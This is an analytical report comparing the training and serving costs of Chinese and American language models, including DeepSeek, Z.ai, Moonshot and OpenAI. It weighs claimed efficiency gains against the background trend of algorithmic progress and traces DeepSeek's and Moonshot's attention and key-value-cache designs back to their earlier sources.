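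### Price per token and cost per task

Customers don't see these costs, only a price per token, which a company can set below cost to win business or above it to make a profit. Zhou, Kourabi and Patel (2025), in *DeepSeek Debrief*, write that R1's launch price undercut the leading model of the time. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek was serving R1 at cost to gain market share. They noted that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model a month earlier, and thought Google was unlikely to be selling at cost.

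A model's price and its cost can move in opposite directions. According to Z.ai's accounts, the average price developers paid for its models through its online service rose by about 101% between the start of 2026 and late August, while its cost of producing a token fell by 80%. Judging efficiency by price would have suggested that Z.ai was getting worse at running its models.

These two changes would raise the ratio of price to cost about tenfold. Across the whole business, that would have pushed the gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service) above 90%, but it was only 24.6% in the first half of 2026, compared with about 19% for 2025. One explanation is that the half-year accounts end before the full change had happened. Another is that the 80% fall may apply to only part of Z.ai's traffic. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation matters more, so the 80%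 figure is weaker evidence than the margin.

A customer's cost per task depends on the number and kind of tokens the model uses. Developers usually charge separately for fresh input, cached input and output. Cached input is text that the system has already processed and kept in its key-value cache, so it costs less to read again. The table below shows what three invented jobs would cost on DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini if both models used the same number of tokens. The spring prices are those that CAISI, a US government testing body, used in its evaluation of V4 Pro. DeepSeek's later peak prices come from *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026), an account of a research project that used the model.

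| Job | V4 Pro, spring 2026 | V4 Pro, later peak price | GPT-5.4 mini, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem: 2,000 fresh input tokens, 20,000 output | $0.07 | $0.08 | $0.09 |
| Long document: 200,000 fresh input, 5,000 output | $0.37 | $0.28 | $0.17 |
| Coding session: 5 million cached input, 100,000 fresh, 20,000 output | $0.32 | $0.43 | $0.54 |

At spring prices, V4 Pro is 20% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on the mathematics problem, 41% cheaper on the coding session and more than twice as expensive on the long document. DeepSeek later halved its prices outside peak hours. That would cut the document job to $0.14, below GPT-5.4 mini's spring price, so which model is cheaper can depend on the time of day.

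Real models also use different numbers of tokens for the same job, as K3's results on the Artificial Analysis tests showed. Using fewer tokens can offset a higher price per token. Z.ai, citing Artificial Analysis, says the cost of a test task stayed at about $0.20 through six versions of its GLM model in 11 months, although the model's average token price roughly doubled during 2026.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tried to measure cost per task directly. In April 2026 it tested V4 Pro, which it placed about eight months behind the leading American models. For the cost comparison, it excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. It then calculated what each model cost on the tasks both had solved, using the developers' listed prices. V4 Pro was cheaper on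 five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's.

Using listed prices is reasonable if the question is what customers pay. But CAISI excluded models with a high price per token before measuring cost per task, and such models can still be cheap per task if they need few tokens. One of the excluded American models might have beaten V4 Pro on cost per task, or V4 Pro might have beaten them all. With only one comparison model, the result can't support a general claim about American and Chinese costs.

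Counting only the tasks that both models solved also leaves out the money spent on failures. Each model solved about 32% of the tasks on CAISI's hacking benchmark, so the comparison excluded more than two-thirds of them. Customers still pay for failed attempts, and hard tasks may well use the most tokens. Dividing each model's total spending by the number of tasks it solved would include the cost of failures.

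CAISI also left two of its nine benchmarks out of the cost comparison, one because its scoring method did not fit and the other because of technical problems in testing GPT-5.4 mini. These were the two held-out benchmarks, whose questions are not public, so all the cost results come from the seven tests on which prior exposure to the questions is harder to rule out. V4 Pro was good value compared with a small American model of similar ability, but an American company was selling similar ability at a broadly similar price.

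### Like-for-like comparisons

A fair comparison uses the same kind of cost for each model. For final training runs, chip-hours are a better measure than dollars because they don't depend on an assumed rental price. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, collects several chip-hour figures for final runs. The table lists them alongside estimates of research spending and chip holdings.

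| Comparison | Chinese developers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | V3: 2.8 million H800 hours | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B: 2.1 million H100 hours; Switzerland's Apertus-70B: about 6 million H200 hours |
| Research compute over about a year | Z.ai: $216 million; MiniMax: $141 million | OpenAI: $5 billion |
| Chips available, around the end of 2024 | DeepSeek and High-Flyer: about 50,000, many of them weaker H20s | OpenAI: equal to about 386,000 H100s |

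OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model released about eight months after V3, in a quarter fewer chip-hours. The later date may explain some of the difference, since training costs fall over time for everyone, and the two models differ in size and ability. But V3's figure is clearly within reach of an American laboratory. V3's engineers did have the harder job in one respect, because the H800's slow links make it difficult to keep thousands of chips working together.

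Apertus is a useful comparison because its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, almost the same number as V3. It uses all of its 70 billion parameters for every token, so the rule of thumb gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly twice V3's total. It also took about twice the chip-hours, so the two teams got a similar amount of calculation from each chip-hour. V3's saving came mostly from its mixture-of-experts design, which uses only 37 billion parameters per token. That part of the low cost came from a method, whoever first devised it, and not from cheap chips or selective accounting.

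For the reasoning stage alone, R1 can be compared with MiniMax's M1. MiniMax used 512 H800s for three weeks on M1's reinforcement learning, or about 258,000 chip-hours at a cost of $530,000. R1 took 147,000 chip-hours on the same type of chip, so its low figure was not unique, at least among Chinese developers. Patel and colleagues put the training cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the tens of millions of dollars, which makes V3 several times cheaper than a leading American model of its day, but not a hundred times cheaper.

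The gap in research budgets is much larger. OpenAI spent about 23 times as much on research compute as Z.ai and 35 times as much as MiniMax, over slightly different periods. DeepSeek's reported claim that it used a twentieth of the compute of leading American companies is therefore in line with these spending ratios. Reaching comparable results with that much compute would be unusual, but the spending figures can't establish whether DeepSeek did. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, of which $4.1 billion went to training models. Z.ai spent about $440 million on all its research that year, including staff.

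Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 H100s in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. If the SemiAnalysis estimate is right, DeepSeek and High-Flyer had the equivalent of at least 20,000 at the start of 2025, counting only H100s and H800s, and at most 50,000, if every H20 were as good as an H100. By these estimates, OpenAI's 2024 computing power was 8 to 19 times theirs. Dividing OpenAI's $5 billion by V3's $5.6 million gives a much larger ratio, almost 900, because it compares a year of research with one training run.

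## Subtracting the cost decline that happens anyway

DeepSeek's V3 was several times cheaper to train than a leading American model of its day, but anyone who trained a model at the end of 2024 instead of the beginning could have had part of that saving. The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls every year. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. A later model's low cost is evidence of innovation only to the extent that the cost is below this trend.

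Chips account for part of the decline. The computing power that a dollar buys in machine learning chips has doubled about every two years, or grown by a factor of 1.4 a year. Developers also find methods and data that get the same result with less compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and express it as a yearly factor, so a factor of 3 means that reaching a given capability takes a third as much compute a year later.

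### How fast the compute requirement falls

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a standard formula in which a model's prediction error depends on its number of parameters, N, and its number of training tokens, D. They then let each parameter and each token count for more with every passing year:

error = A / (N × gᵗ)^a + B / (D × hᵗ)^b

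Here t is time in years, g and h are the yearly improvements, and the other letters are constants. Compute is proportional to N × D by the rule of thumb, so the compute needed for a given error falls by a factor of g × h each year. Ho and colleagues fitted this to about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, a factor of 2.7 a year. The 95% confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a factor of 6.3 to 1.8 a year.

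The estimate covers only pre-training, and it can't separate better methods from better training text. It also assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any date, but whether DeepSeek was more efficient than its rivals is the point in dispute. Anson Ho, the first author, has since called the assumption "clearly false" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He cites an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

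Ho's best guess has nevertheless gone up. Once post-training is included, he thinks the factor is around 10 a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. One of his examples is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on a broad test of knowledge, implying a factor of 2 to 5 a year. He is uneasy about his guess, though, because a factor of 10 a year over the six years between GPT-2 and V3 would mean a millionfold gain, and the two designs don't look different enough to explain it.

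Part of the explanation may be that some methods save more compute the more of it a developer uses. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models and swapped one component at a time. All the improvements together, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the individual gains. At a higher level of performance, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9 to 29.

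Gundlach and colleagues extend that pattern to the much larger training runs of 2023 and estimate total progress since 2012 at a factor of 2.1 a year. They attribute 88% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and the Chinchilla finding about how to balance parameters against training tokens. The extrapolation spans several orders of magnitude, so the exact factor is uncertain. But if they are roughly right, a developer can stay on the trend for years by using known methods on a larger scale.

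Their result also implies that the yearly factor depends on the model chosen as the starting point. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models improves by 63% a year when measured against the LSTM. The same series has a constant advantage of about a factor of 2 over an ordinary Transformer, so its yearly progress by that measure is zero. V3's admirers compare it with another recent model, which requires a trend estimated from recent models, the hardest ones to get data on.

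Data is the other part of the explanation. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by training small models with the published recipes and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text cut the compute needed for a given score on ten fairly easy benchmarks by a factor of 12, while better model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of only 1.57 a year. Patel and Han attribute the low figure partly to the small scale of their runs, and think model research mattered mainly because it made much larger runs possible.

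Anyone can download those text collections, so a follower can get much of the yearly saving without inventing anything. The saving may also look larger than it is if the better data mainly raises benchmark scores. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that Alibaba trained Qwen3 on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions to make it good at benchmarks. Meta's older Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, and Millidge suspects it still retains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008.

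### Falling prices

Prices for using models have dropped even faster than training costs. Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends* tracks the price of the cheapest model available at a given level of performance. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. For other performance levels and tests, the factor ranged from 9 to 900 a year. The table shows the successive record-low prices for matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same science questions.

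| Model | Release | Price per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | $6.00 | 56% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | $2.19 | 61% |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | $0.48 | 57% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | $0.18 | 62% |

V3's price was less than a tenth of Sonnet's, and six weeks later Google offered an even lower one. Epoch AI's fitted line gives an expected price of $0.41 at V3's release date, so V3 was slightly more expensive than the trend. A trend based on four models is weak evidence, and price is a poor guide to cost, but nothing here suggests that V3's price departed from the existing decline.

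Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found slower declines by measuring the price of running a whole benchmark instead of the price per token. Between April 2024 and late 2025, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They then looked only at open-weight models, which sell close to cost because many companies can host them, and divided out the improvement in chips. That left a factor of about 3 a year for algorithmic progress in running models.

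These rates all hold capability fixed. Prices fall much more slowly within a product class, because the products keep getting better. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that the price of economy models halved every 1.1 years and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years. Comparing a cheap Chinese model with the price decline of a whole tier would make the model look more exceptional than it is.

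### Amodei's argument about V3

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used the trend to argue that V3 was not a breakthrough in cost. His essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, mainly defended the chip controls, and DeepSeek competes with his company. But he was also one of the few people who knew what a leading American model had cost.

Amodei guessed that the cost of a given capability was falling by a factor of perhaps 4 a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train nine to twelve months before he wrote, so one would expect an equally capable model to cost 3 to 4 times less by the end of 2024. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by a factor of about 2, meaning that half of Sonnet's budget would have been enough to match V3. A model of V3's quality could therefore cost 8 times less than Sonnet without anything unusual having happened. He concluded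 that V3 was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

His numbers aren't quite consistent. The factor of 8 assumes a full year of progress, but he also says V3 came close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. If costs fall by a factor of 4 a year, they fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 over that period, and doubling this for V3's lower quality gives 4.5 to 6.3. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3's reported $5.6 million was 5.4 times less, which is within that range. So his essay supports "on trend", but "probably not even that" depends on either using the full year or assuming a lower cost for Sonnet.

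A model on the trend can also contain real inventions, since the trend is made up of many laboratories' inventions. Amodei credited V3 with "genuine and impressive innovations" in handling the key-value cache and in pushing the mixture of experts further, and he repeated the point in an interview with ChinaTalk. He also thought it significant that the first company to demonstrate the expected saving was Chinese, which had never happened before. But he disputed the idea that V3 had changed the economics of the field.

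In *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay, one commenter objected that he had passed over R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1. That objection is about whether a method is new. A cost trend can't measure this, because a model could be on trend for cost and still contain an important new idea.

### Calculating the excess

Amodei's reasoning can be written as a formula:

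excess efficiency = observed cost ratio / (yearly factor ^ years of lag)

The observed cost ratio is the earlier model's cost divided by the later one's. The lag is the time between their training runs. A result of 1 means the later model cost exactly what the trend predicts, and a result of 2 means it cost half as much as expected.

If Sonnet cost $30 million to train, V3 cost $5.6 million nine months later, and costs were falling by a factor of 4 a year, then V3 was 5.4 times cheaper (30 / 5.6). The trend alone would have made it 2.8 times cheaper (4^0.75). Dividing 5.4 by 2.8 gives 1.9, so on these assumptions V3 was about twice as efficient as the trend would predict. A factor of 4 is reasonable for costs in dollars, because Ho and colleagues found a factor of 2.7 a year, and multiplying that by 1.4 for better chips gives 3.8.

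The table changes one assumption at a time. V3's two other costs are based on renting its chips at $1.50 or $3 an hour instead of $2.

| Assumption changed | Excess efficiency |
|---|---|
| None | 1.9 |
| Sonnet cost $20 million | 1.3 |
| Sonnet cost $50 million | 3.2 |
| V3 cost $4.2 million | 2.5 |
| V3 cost $8.4 million | 1.3 |
| Lag of 7 months | 2.4 |
| Lag of 12 months | 1.3 |
| Yearly factor of 2 | 3.2 |
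| Yearly factor of 10 | 0.95 |
| V3 worse than Sonnet by a factor of 2 | 0.95 |

Picking every assumption against V3 gives about 0.1, and picking every one in its favour gives about 8. That range is too wide to show whether DeepSeek beat the trend. Two assumptions can each remove the excess on their own: how fast costs fall each year and how good V3 is. If V3 was as good as Sonnet, it beat the trend as long as costs were falling by less than a factor of about 9 a year. If Amodei's quality discount is right, that threshold drops to 3.7, very close to the usual estimates of the yearly decline.

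The choice of American model matters just as much. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as much. The guess assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that its reasoning training took little extra compute, so in effect it compares V3 with GPT-4o, which came out about seven months earlier. If the trend is a factor of 2.7 a year, it explains a 1.8-fold saving and leaves a 5.6-fold excess. Even at a factor of 10 a year, the excess is 2.6-fold. This comparison looks much better for DeepSeek, but Epoch AI calls the figure for o1 speculative, and GPT-4o may have been a less efficient model than Sonnet.

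The formula can't tell whether an excess comes from DeepSeek's own methods, unusually good data or another company's model outputs.

### Kimi K3 and the same trend

Moonshot's efficiency claim for K3 fits the trend more closely. The company says on its Kimi blog that K3's "overall scaling efficiency" is about 2.5 times that of K2, released a year earlier, and credits changes in architecture along with better training and data recipes. Because the lag is one year, the formula divides 2.5 by the yearly factor. The result is 1.2 on the estimate of Gundlach and colleagues, 0.9 on that of Ho and colleagues, and 0.25 on Ho's later guess of 10. The claimed improvement is therefore about what a year of progress in pre-training would bring, and well short of the fastest estimates.

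*Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains Moonshot's figure as the improvement in the model for a given amount of training compute. If so, the figure leaves out cheaper chips and most of what K3's new attention design saves when the finished model reads long inputs. The right comparison is then with the estimates for pre-training, since Ho's factor of 10 includes post-training. Moonshot's announcement doesn't give the test or the amount of compute behind the figure, and if efficiency gains grow with scale, the figure could depend on the amount of compute.

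The claim also compares K3 only with Moonshot's own earlier model. It describes how fast the company improved over a year, but not whether K2 was ahead of or behind the field. If K2 was already unusually efficient, Moonshot would still be ahead even if it had improved only at the average rate.

Moonshot used the gain from its better methods to build a stronger model rather than a cheaper one. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, so by the formula for compute, K2's pre-training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to V3's total. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* (genaiassembling) reports about 104 billion active parameters for K3, so each training token takes more than three times as much compute to process as it did for K2.

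### Who benefits from cheaper training

Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given capability. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, even for the richest developers.

Amodei's essay uses illustrative numbers to show how spending and efficiency work together. Suppose a $10 million model solves 40% of a set of coding tasks and a $100 million model solves 60%, with each tenfold increase in spending adding 20 points. If methods then become four times as efficient, the effect is the same as quadrupling everyone's spending, and every score rises by about 12 points. The smaller developer now reaches 52%, which would have cost it about $40 million before. The larger one reaches 72%, so the gap is still 20 points.

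In this example the smaller developer needs a tenfold gain in efficiency to match the larger one's old score. That takes 20 months if efficiency improves by a factor of 4 a year, and 12 months if it improves by a factor of 10. A follower with less money and no special insight should therefore trail by a steady lag. V3's developer spent 5.4 times less than Sonnet's, which implies a wait of about 14.5 months at a factor of 4 a year, but V3 arrived after about nine. If V3 was also worse by a factor of 2, the expected wait shrinks to 8.5 months, and V3 was not early.

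The real pattern may favour the leaders more than this. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with the most compute gain the most from methods that work better at scale. Pilz and colleagues add that leading companies have raised their spending faster than everyone else and may keep some of their best methods private. Followers do better on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Once systems that read handwritten digits had passed 99% accuracy, a larger budget could improve them only slightly. For the same reason, a cheaper model can look as good as the leaders' models on a benchmark those models have nearly solved.

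### How followers help to make the trend

The price trend includes the followers it is used to judge. V3 is one of only four models behind Epoch AI's price line for Sonnet-level science answers. Refitting the line without V3 lowers the expected price at V3's release from $0.41 to about $0.38, so the effect is small in this case. But the refitted line still depends on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google launched after V3 had appeared at $0.48.

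Cheap models may also force other companies to cut their prices. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* notes an irregular drop around May 2024, and suggests that cheap open models may have pushed down the prices of the proprietary models that followed. DeepSeek released its low-priced V2 that month. *The Price of Progress* reports a sudden price drop among closed models in the middle range of performance that open-weight models did not share, which hints at the same effect. Such cuts make the overall trend steeper, so the next cheap Chinese model looks less impressive against it.

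Methods also spread between laboratories. Amodei expected both American and Chinese laboratories to apply any of DeepSeek's efficiency gains that the Americans had not already found. If they did, DeepSeek's work lowered everyone's costs in 2025, and measuring a later DeepSeek model against that year's trend would subtract the company's own contribution. The same problem applies to Google, whose Transformer accounts for a large share of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues measured. The formula therefore measures only a developer's lead at one moment and leaves out its earlier contributions to the trend.

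Distillation distorts the trend in the opposite direction, making efficiency gains look larger than they are. Researchers usually count only the distilled model's training compute and leave out that of its teacher, the model it learned from. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho describes, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, but that 3% doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher. Some studies try to exclude distilled models, which is difficult when developers don't disclose what they trained on. Both the trend and any one model's excess efficiency can therefore include savings that depend on compute another company paid for.

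## Tracing the attention methods to their sources

Finding out who came up with the ideas that made Chinese models cheap requires searching the published record one technique at a time. The strongest claims for original Chinese methods concern attention, and they are unusually easy to check because anyone can calculate the savings from a few published settings.

### Why long texts are expensive

For every token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process the newest token, the layer compares its query with the key of each earlier token. The better the match, the more of the earlier token's value goes into the result:

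output = sum over earlier tokens j of softmax(q · kⱼ / √d) × vⱼ

Here q is the new token's query, kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value of token j, and d is the length of a key. Softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Each layer makes many of these comparisons in parallel, in "heads" that each have their own queries, keys and values.

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the model computes them once and stores them in the key-value cache. It still has to compare each new token with every earlier one. The 1,000th token needs 1,000 comparisons per head, and a text of n tokens needs about n²/2 in total. A text a thousand times longer therefore needs about a million times as many comparisons.

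The cache itself takes up memory, and the chip has to read through it for every new token. Its size is a simple product:

cache size = tokens × layers × numbers stored per token in each layer × bytes per number

In a standard layer, the heads divide the model's width, so a token's keys together take as many numbers as the model is wide, and so do its values. V3 is 7,168 numbers wide, so it would need 14,336 numbers per token in each layer. With 61 layers and two bytes per number, the cache for a million-token text would take about 1.75 terabytes, filling the memory of 22 H800 chips for a single user.

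### Latent attention

Google researchers had already found designs that store fewer numbers per token. In multi-query attention, from 2019, all the heads in a layer share one key and one value per token. In grouped-query attention, from 2023, each small group of heads shares one key and one value. A common setting has eight groups and 128 numbers in each key and value, so it stores 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers per token. Both designs lose some quality compared with standard attention, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025).

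DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention with V2 in May 2024. Heads no longer share keys and values directly. Instead, the layer squeezes the information behind all of them into one short list, the latent, and stores only that:

c = D × h

keys = Uₖ × c, values = Uᵥ × c

Here h is the token's list of 7,168 numbers, and c is the latent, a list of 512. D, Uₖ and Uᵥ are tables of weights learned in training. D has 512 rows and 7,168 columns, so it compresses h into c. The two U tables expand c into separate keys and values for each head.

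Expanding the latent of every earlier token at every step would take a lot of arithmetic. Instead, the model transforms each new query once and compares it directly with the stored latents. This works because comparing Uₖᵀ × q with c gives the same score as comparing q with Uₖ × c.

Word order complicates this because most language models mark a token's position by rotating its key through an angle that depends on that position. The rotation would come between q and Uₖ and differ for every token, so the model could no longer transform the query just once. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes DeepSeek's solution, a separate 64-number key that carries only the position and that all heads share. This brings the total to 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token.

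| Design | Numbers per token in each layer | Cache for a million tokens (61 layers, 2 bytes per number) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 14,336 | 1,749 GB |
| Grouped-query attention, 8 groups | 2,048 | 250 GB |
| Latent attention | 576 | 70 GB |
| Multi-query attention | 256 | 31 GB |

Latent attention stores about 25 times less data than standard attention, but only 3.6 times less than grouped-query attention, which many developers were already using. Multi-query attention needs even less memory, so the case for latent attention depends on its quality. The 2025 review reports that it outperforms standard attention, while the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes the two only as comparable. Both assessments rest on DeepSeek's work. Even if the two are only comparable, latent attention would offer a better trade-off between memory and quality than Google's grouped-query and multi-query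 designs.

Saving memory this way requires extra arithmetic. A transformed query has 576 numbers to compare, 4.5 times the 128 an ordinary head might have. *AMLA* (2025), a paper on running latent attention on Huawei's Ascend chips, describes this as shifting the bottleneck from memory to computation. Whether the memory saved is worth the extra arithmetic depends on the chip.

Latent attention counts as a new method, though a sceptic could call it an improvement. Compressing a large table into two narrow ones was a familiar idea that LoRA had used three years earlier. Once the model compares queries directly with the latents, all heads read the same stored entry, and DeepSeek calls this the multi-query mode of latent attention. But an ordinary multi-query layer gives every head the same key, while here each head applies its own expansion to the shared entry. Together with the separate position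 key, this makes latent attention a different mechanism rather than a reproduction of a published American design, and later papers credit it to DeepSeek.

### Sparse attention

Latent attention shrinks the cache, but V3 still compares each new token with every earlier one. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) addresses this with DeepSeek Sparse Attention. A small component called the indexer gives each earlier token a rough relevance score, and the full attention calculation uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. At the 128,000th token, this cuts the main calculation by a factor of about 62.

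The team added the indexer to a finished model, V3.1-Terminus. They first froze the rest of the model and trained the indexer for 1,000 steps to predict which tokens full attention would weight most heavily. They then turned on the selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens to adapt it to using only part of the text.

The comparison is unusually clean because only the attention changed in the architecture and both models had the same kind of post-training. Their ratings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, were close in November 2025. On an outside test of reasoning over long documents, the sparse version scored four points higher. Its extra 944 billion tokens of training, about 6% of the amount used to pre-train V3, may explain some of that gap. The comparison still supports DeepSeek's main claim that quality would not fall.

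Researchers had been looking for ways to skip comparisons for years. OpenAI's Sparse Transformer (2019) used fixed patterns, and Google's Reformer (2020) grouped tokens by similarity. DeepSeek's Native Sparse Attention, from early 2025, selected whole blocks of tokens. DeepSeek Sparse Attention counts as an "improvement" on this report's scale because its trained indexer is a better way of choosing which comparisons to make and works in a very large model.

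The indexer in sparse attention still scores all earlier tokens, so its work grows with the square of the text length, though each score takes little compute. *IndexCache* (2026) points out that every layer repeats this search, which takes up a significant part of attention's compute in long texts. Sparse attention also doesn't shrink the cache, because the indexer might select any earlier token later.

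### Compressing tokens together

V4 goes further and merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens. Compressed Sparse Attention combines every four tokens into one entry, using a weighted average with weights learned in training. An indexer then picks the most relevant entries, up to 1,024 in V4-Pro. Heavily Compressed Attention merges 128 tokens into one entry and uses all the entries. The two kinds of layer alternate, and both keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed because recent words usually matter most.

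In a text of a million tokens, a sparse layer reads 1,024 of about 250,000 entries, while a heavily compressed layer reads all of its roughly 7,800. Standard attention would read a million entries in every layer.

The *DeepSeek-V4* report puts the cache at about 2% of what a common grouped-query design would need, and the published settings confirm this. A compressed entry has 512 numbers, 64 stored in two bytes each and the rest in one, for a total of 576 bytes. The indexer's key adds 64 bytes, and four tokens share the entry and key, so each token needs 160 bytes. A heavily compressed layer needs only 4.5 bytes per token, so the average across layers is about 82. Grouped-query attention with eight groups needs 4,096 bytes, about 50 times as much. Nearly a factor of two of that saving comes from storing most numbers in one byte, which has nothing to do with the design of the attention.

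V4-Pro's savings over V3.2 at a million tokens (27% of the computation, 10% of the cache) are less useful as evidence for the attention design. Raschka, who writes technical explanations of language models, attributes them to the whole model, since DeepSeek also changed the training data, the optimiser, the numerical precision and other parts of the architecture. He also notes that compression loses some detail about individual tokens in older text. The settings determine the cache size, but it is unclear how much the compression reduces quality. V4 scores better on benchmarks, but the other changes could have more than made up for a loss from compression.

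Both designs improve on earlier work. Compressed Sparse Attention adds merging to DeepSeek's existing indexer. Heavily Compressed Attention closely resembles DeepMind's 2019 Compressive Transformer, which compressed older parts of the cache into fewer, coarser entries. V4's attention also includes a small mechanism that lets a head give almost no weight to any token, which DeepSeek credits to OpenAI and to a 2024 paper.

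The methods that produce these savings also make the model more complex to serve. The developers of vLLM, widely used open-source software for running language models, write that V4's mixture of attention types makes the cache much harder to manage.

### Sharing the cache between layers

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek's September 2026 report on a smaller model, sorts the ways of shrinking a cache into three kinds: storing fewer numbers in each entry, as grouped-query and latent attention do; making one entry serve several tokens, as V4 does; and letting several layers use the same entries. V4.1-Flash relies mostly on sharing between layers. Of its 40 layers, 38 look back over the whole text, but only four of those create a long-term cache, which the other 34 reuse.

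DeepSeek reports a total of 890 bytes of cache per token, and calculating from the settings gives exactly that figure. Each entry takes 356 bytes, of which 288 hold its main content, now stored at about four bits per number, and 68 hold the indexer's key. Three of the four caches hold one entry for every two tokens and the last holds one per token, which makes 2.5 entries, or 890 bytes, per token. V4-Flash needed about four times as much. DeepSeek's original V1 needed 437 times as much, even with grouped-query attention.

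V4.1-Flash also splits its layers in half. The upper half takes its long-term cache directly from the lower half's output, so the model can process all but the last 128 tokens of a long prompt using only the lower half. This matters for AI agents, which process far more text than they generate.

DeepSeek credits the split to YOCO, a 2024 design by researchers at Microsoft and Tsinghua University, and the four-bit storage to an Nvidia format. Other groups had also shared caches between layers. V4.1-Flash improves on the earlier work its report cites by combining these methods more thoroughly.

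The report describes the quality loss from four-bit storage as marginal. V4.1-Flash outperforms V4-Flash overall, but that doesn't show the smaller cache is harmless, because V4.1-Flash also has nearly twice as many parameters and trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion.

V4.1-Flash drops Heavily Compressed Attention. It merges tokens only in pairs in its lower half and not at all in its upper half, which suggests that merging tokens had a drawback. DeepSeek may have found that sharing between layers saves memory with less damage, although simpler software would also be a good reason for the change.

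### Delta attention

Moonshot's main contribution is Kimi Delta Attention, which replaces the growing cache in most layers with a fixed-size memory. The method belongs to a line of research that began outside China.

Linear attention, published in 2020 by researchers in Switzerland and the United States, leaves out the softmax. This lets the model add the product of each token's key and value to a running table S, then discard the key and value. To compute attention, it multiplies S by the query. With 128 numbers in each key and value, S holds 16,384 numbers per head, however long the text is. A layer with 32 such heads would hold about 524,000 numbers, a size that latent attention's cache would reach after about 910 tokens.

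A plain sum never forgets, so old entries pile up and interfere with new ones. Each later design changed how S is updated:

| Design | New S after each token | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention (2020) | S + k vᵀ | Adds every pair and keeps all of them |
| DeltaNet (2021) | (I − β k kᵀ) S + β k vᵀ | Replaces the old value stored under a similar key |
| Gated DeltaNet (2025) | α (I − β k kᵀ) S + β k vᵀ | Also fades the whole table at one rate |
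| Kimi Delta Attention (2025) | (I − β k kᵀ) Diag(α) S + β k vᵀ | Fades each of 128 rows at its own rate |

In these formulas, k and v are the new token's key and value, and I is the identity matrix, so multiplying S by I leaves S unchanged. β sets how strongly the new pair overwrites the old one, and α is the share of the old memory that the model keeps. The model computes new values of β and α for each token.

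DeltaNet came from a Swiss laboratory, and Gated DeltaNet from researchers at MIT and Nvidia. Songlin Yang, the first author of Gated DeltaNet, is also one of the 59 authors of Moonshot's paper, so some of the knowledge reached Moonshot through a person as well as through publications. Another design, Gated Linear Attention, already had separate fading rates. Kimi Delta Attention is therefore an improvement on well-documented earlier designs. Work continues on both sides, and *The Query Knows What to Forget* (2026) cites a second version of Gated DeltaNet from 2026 alongside Moonshot's design.

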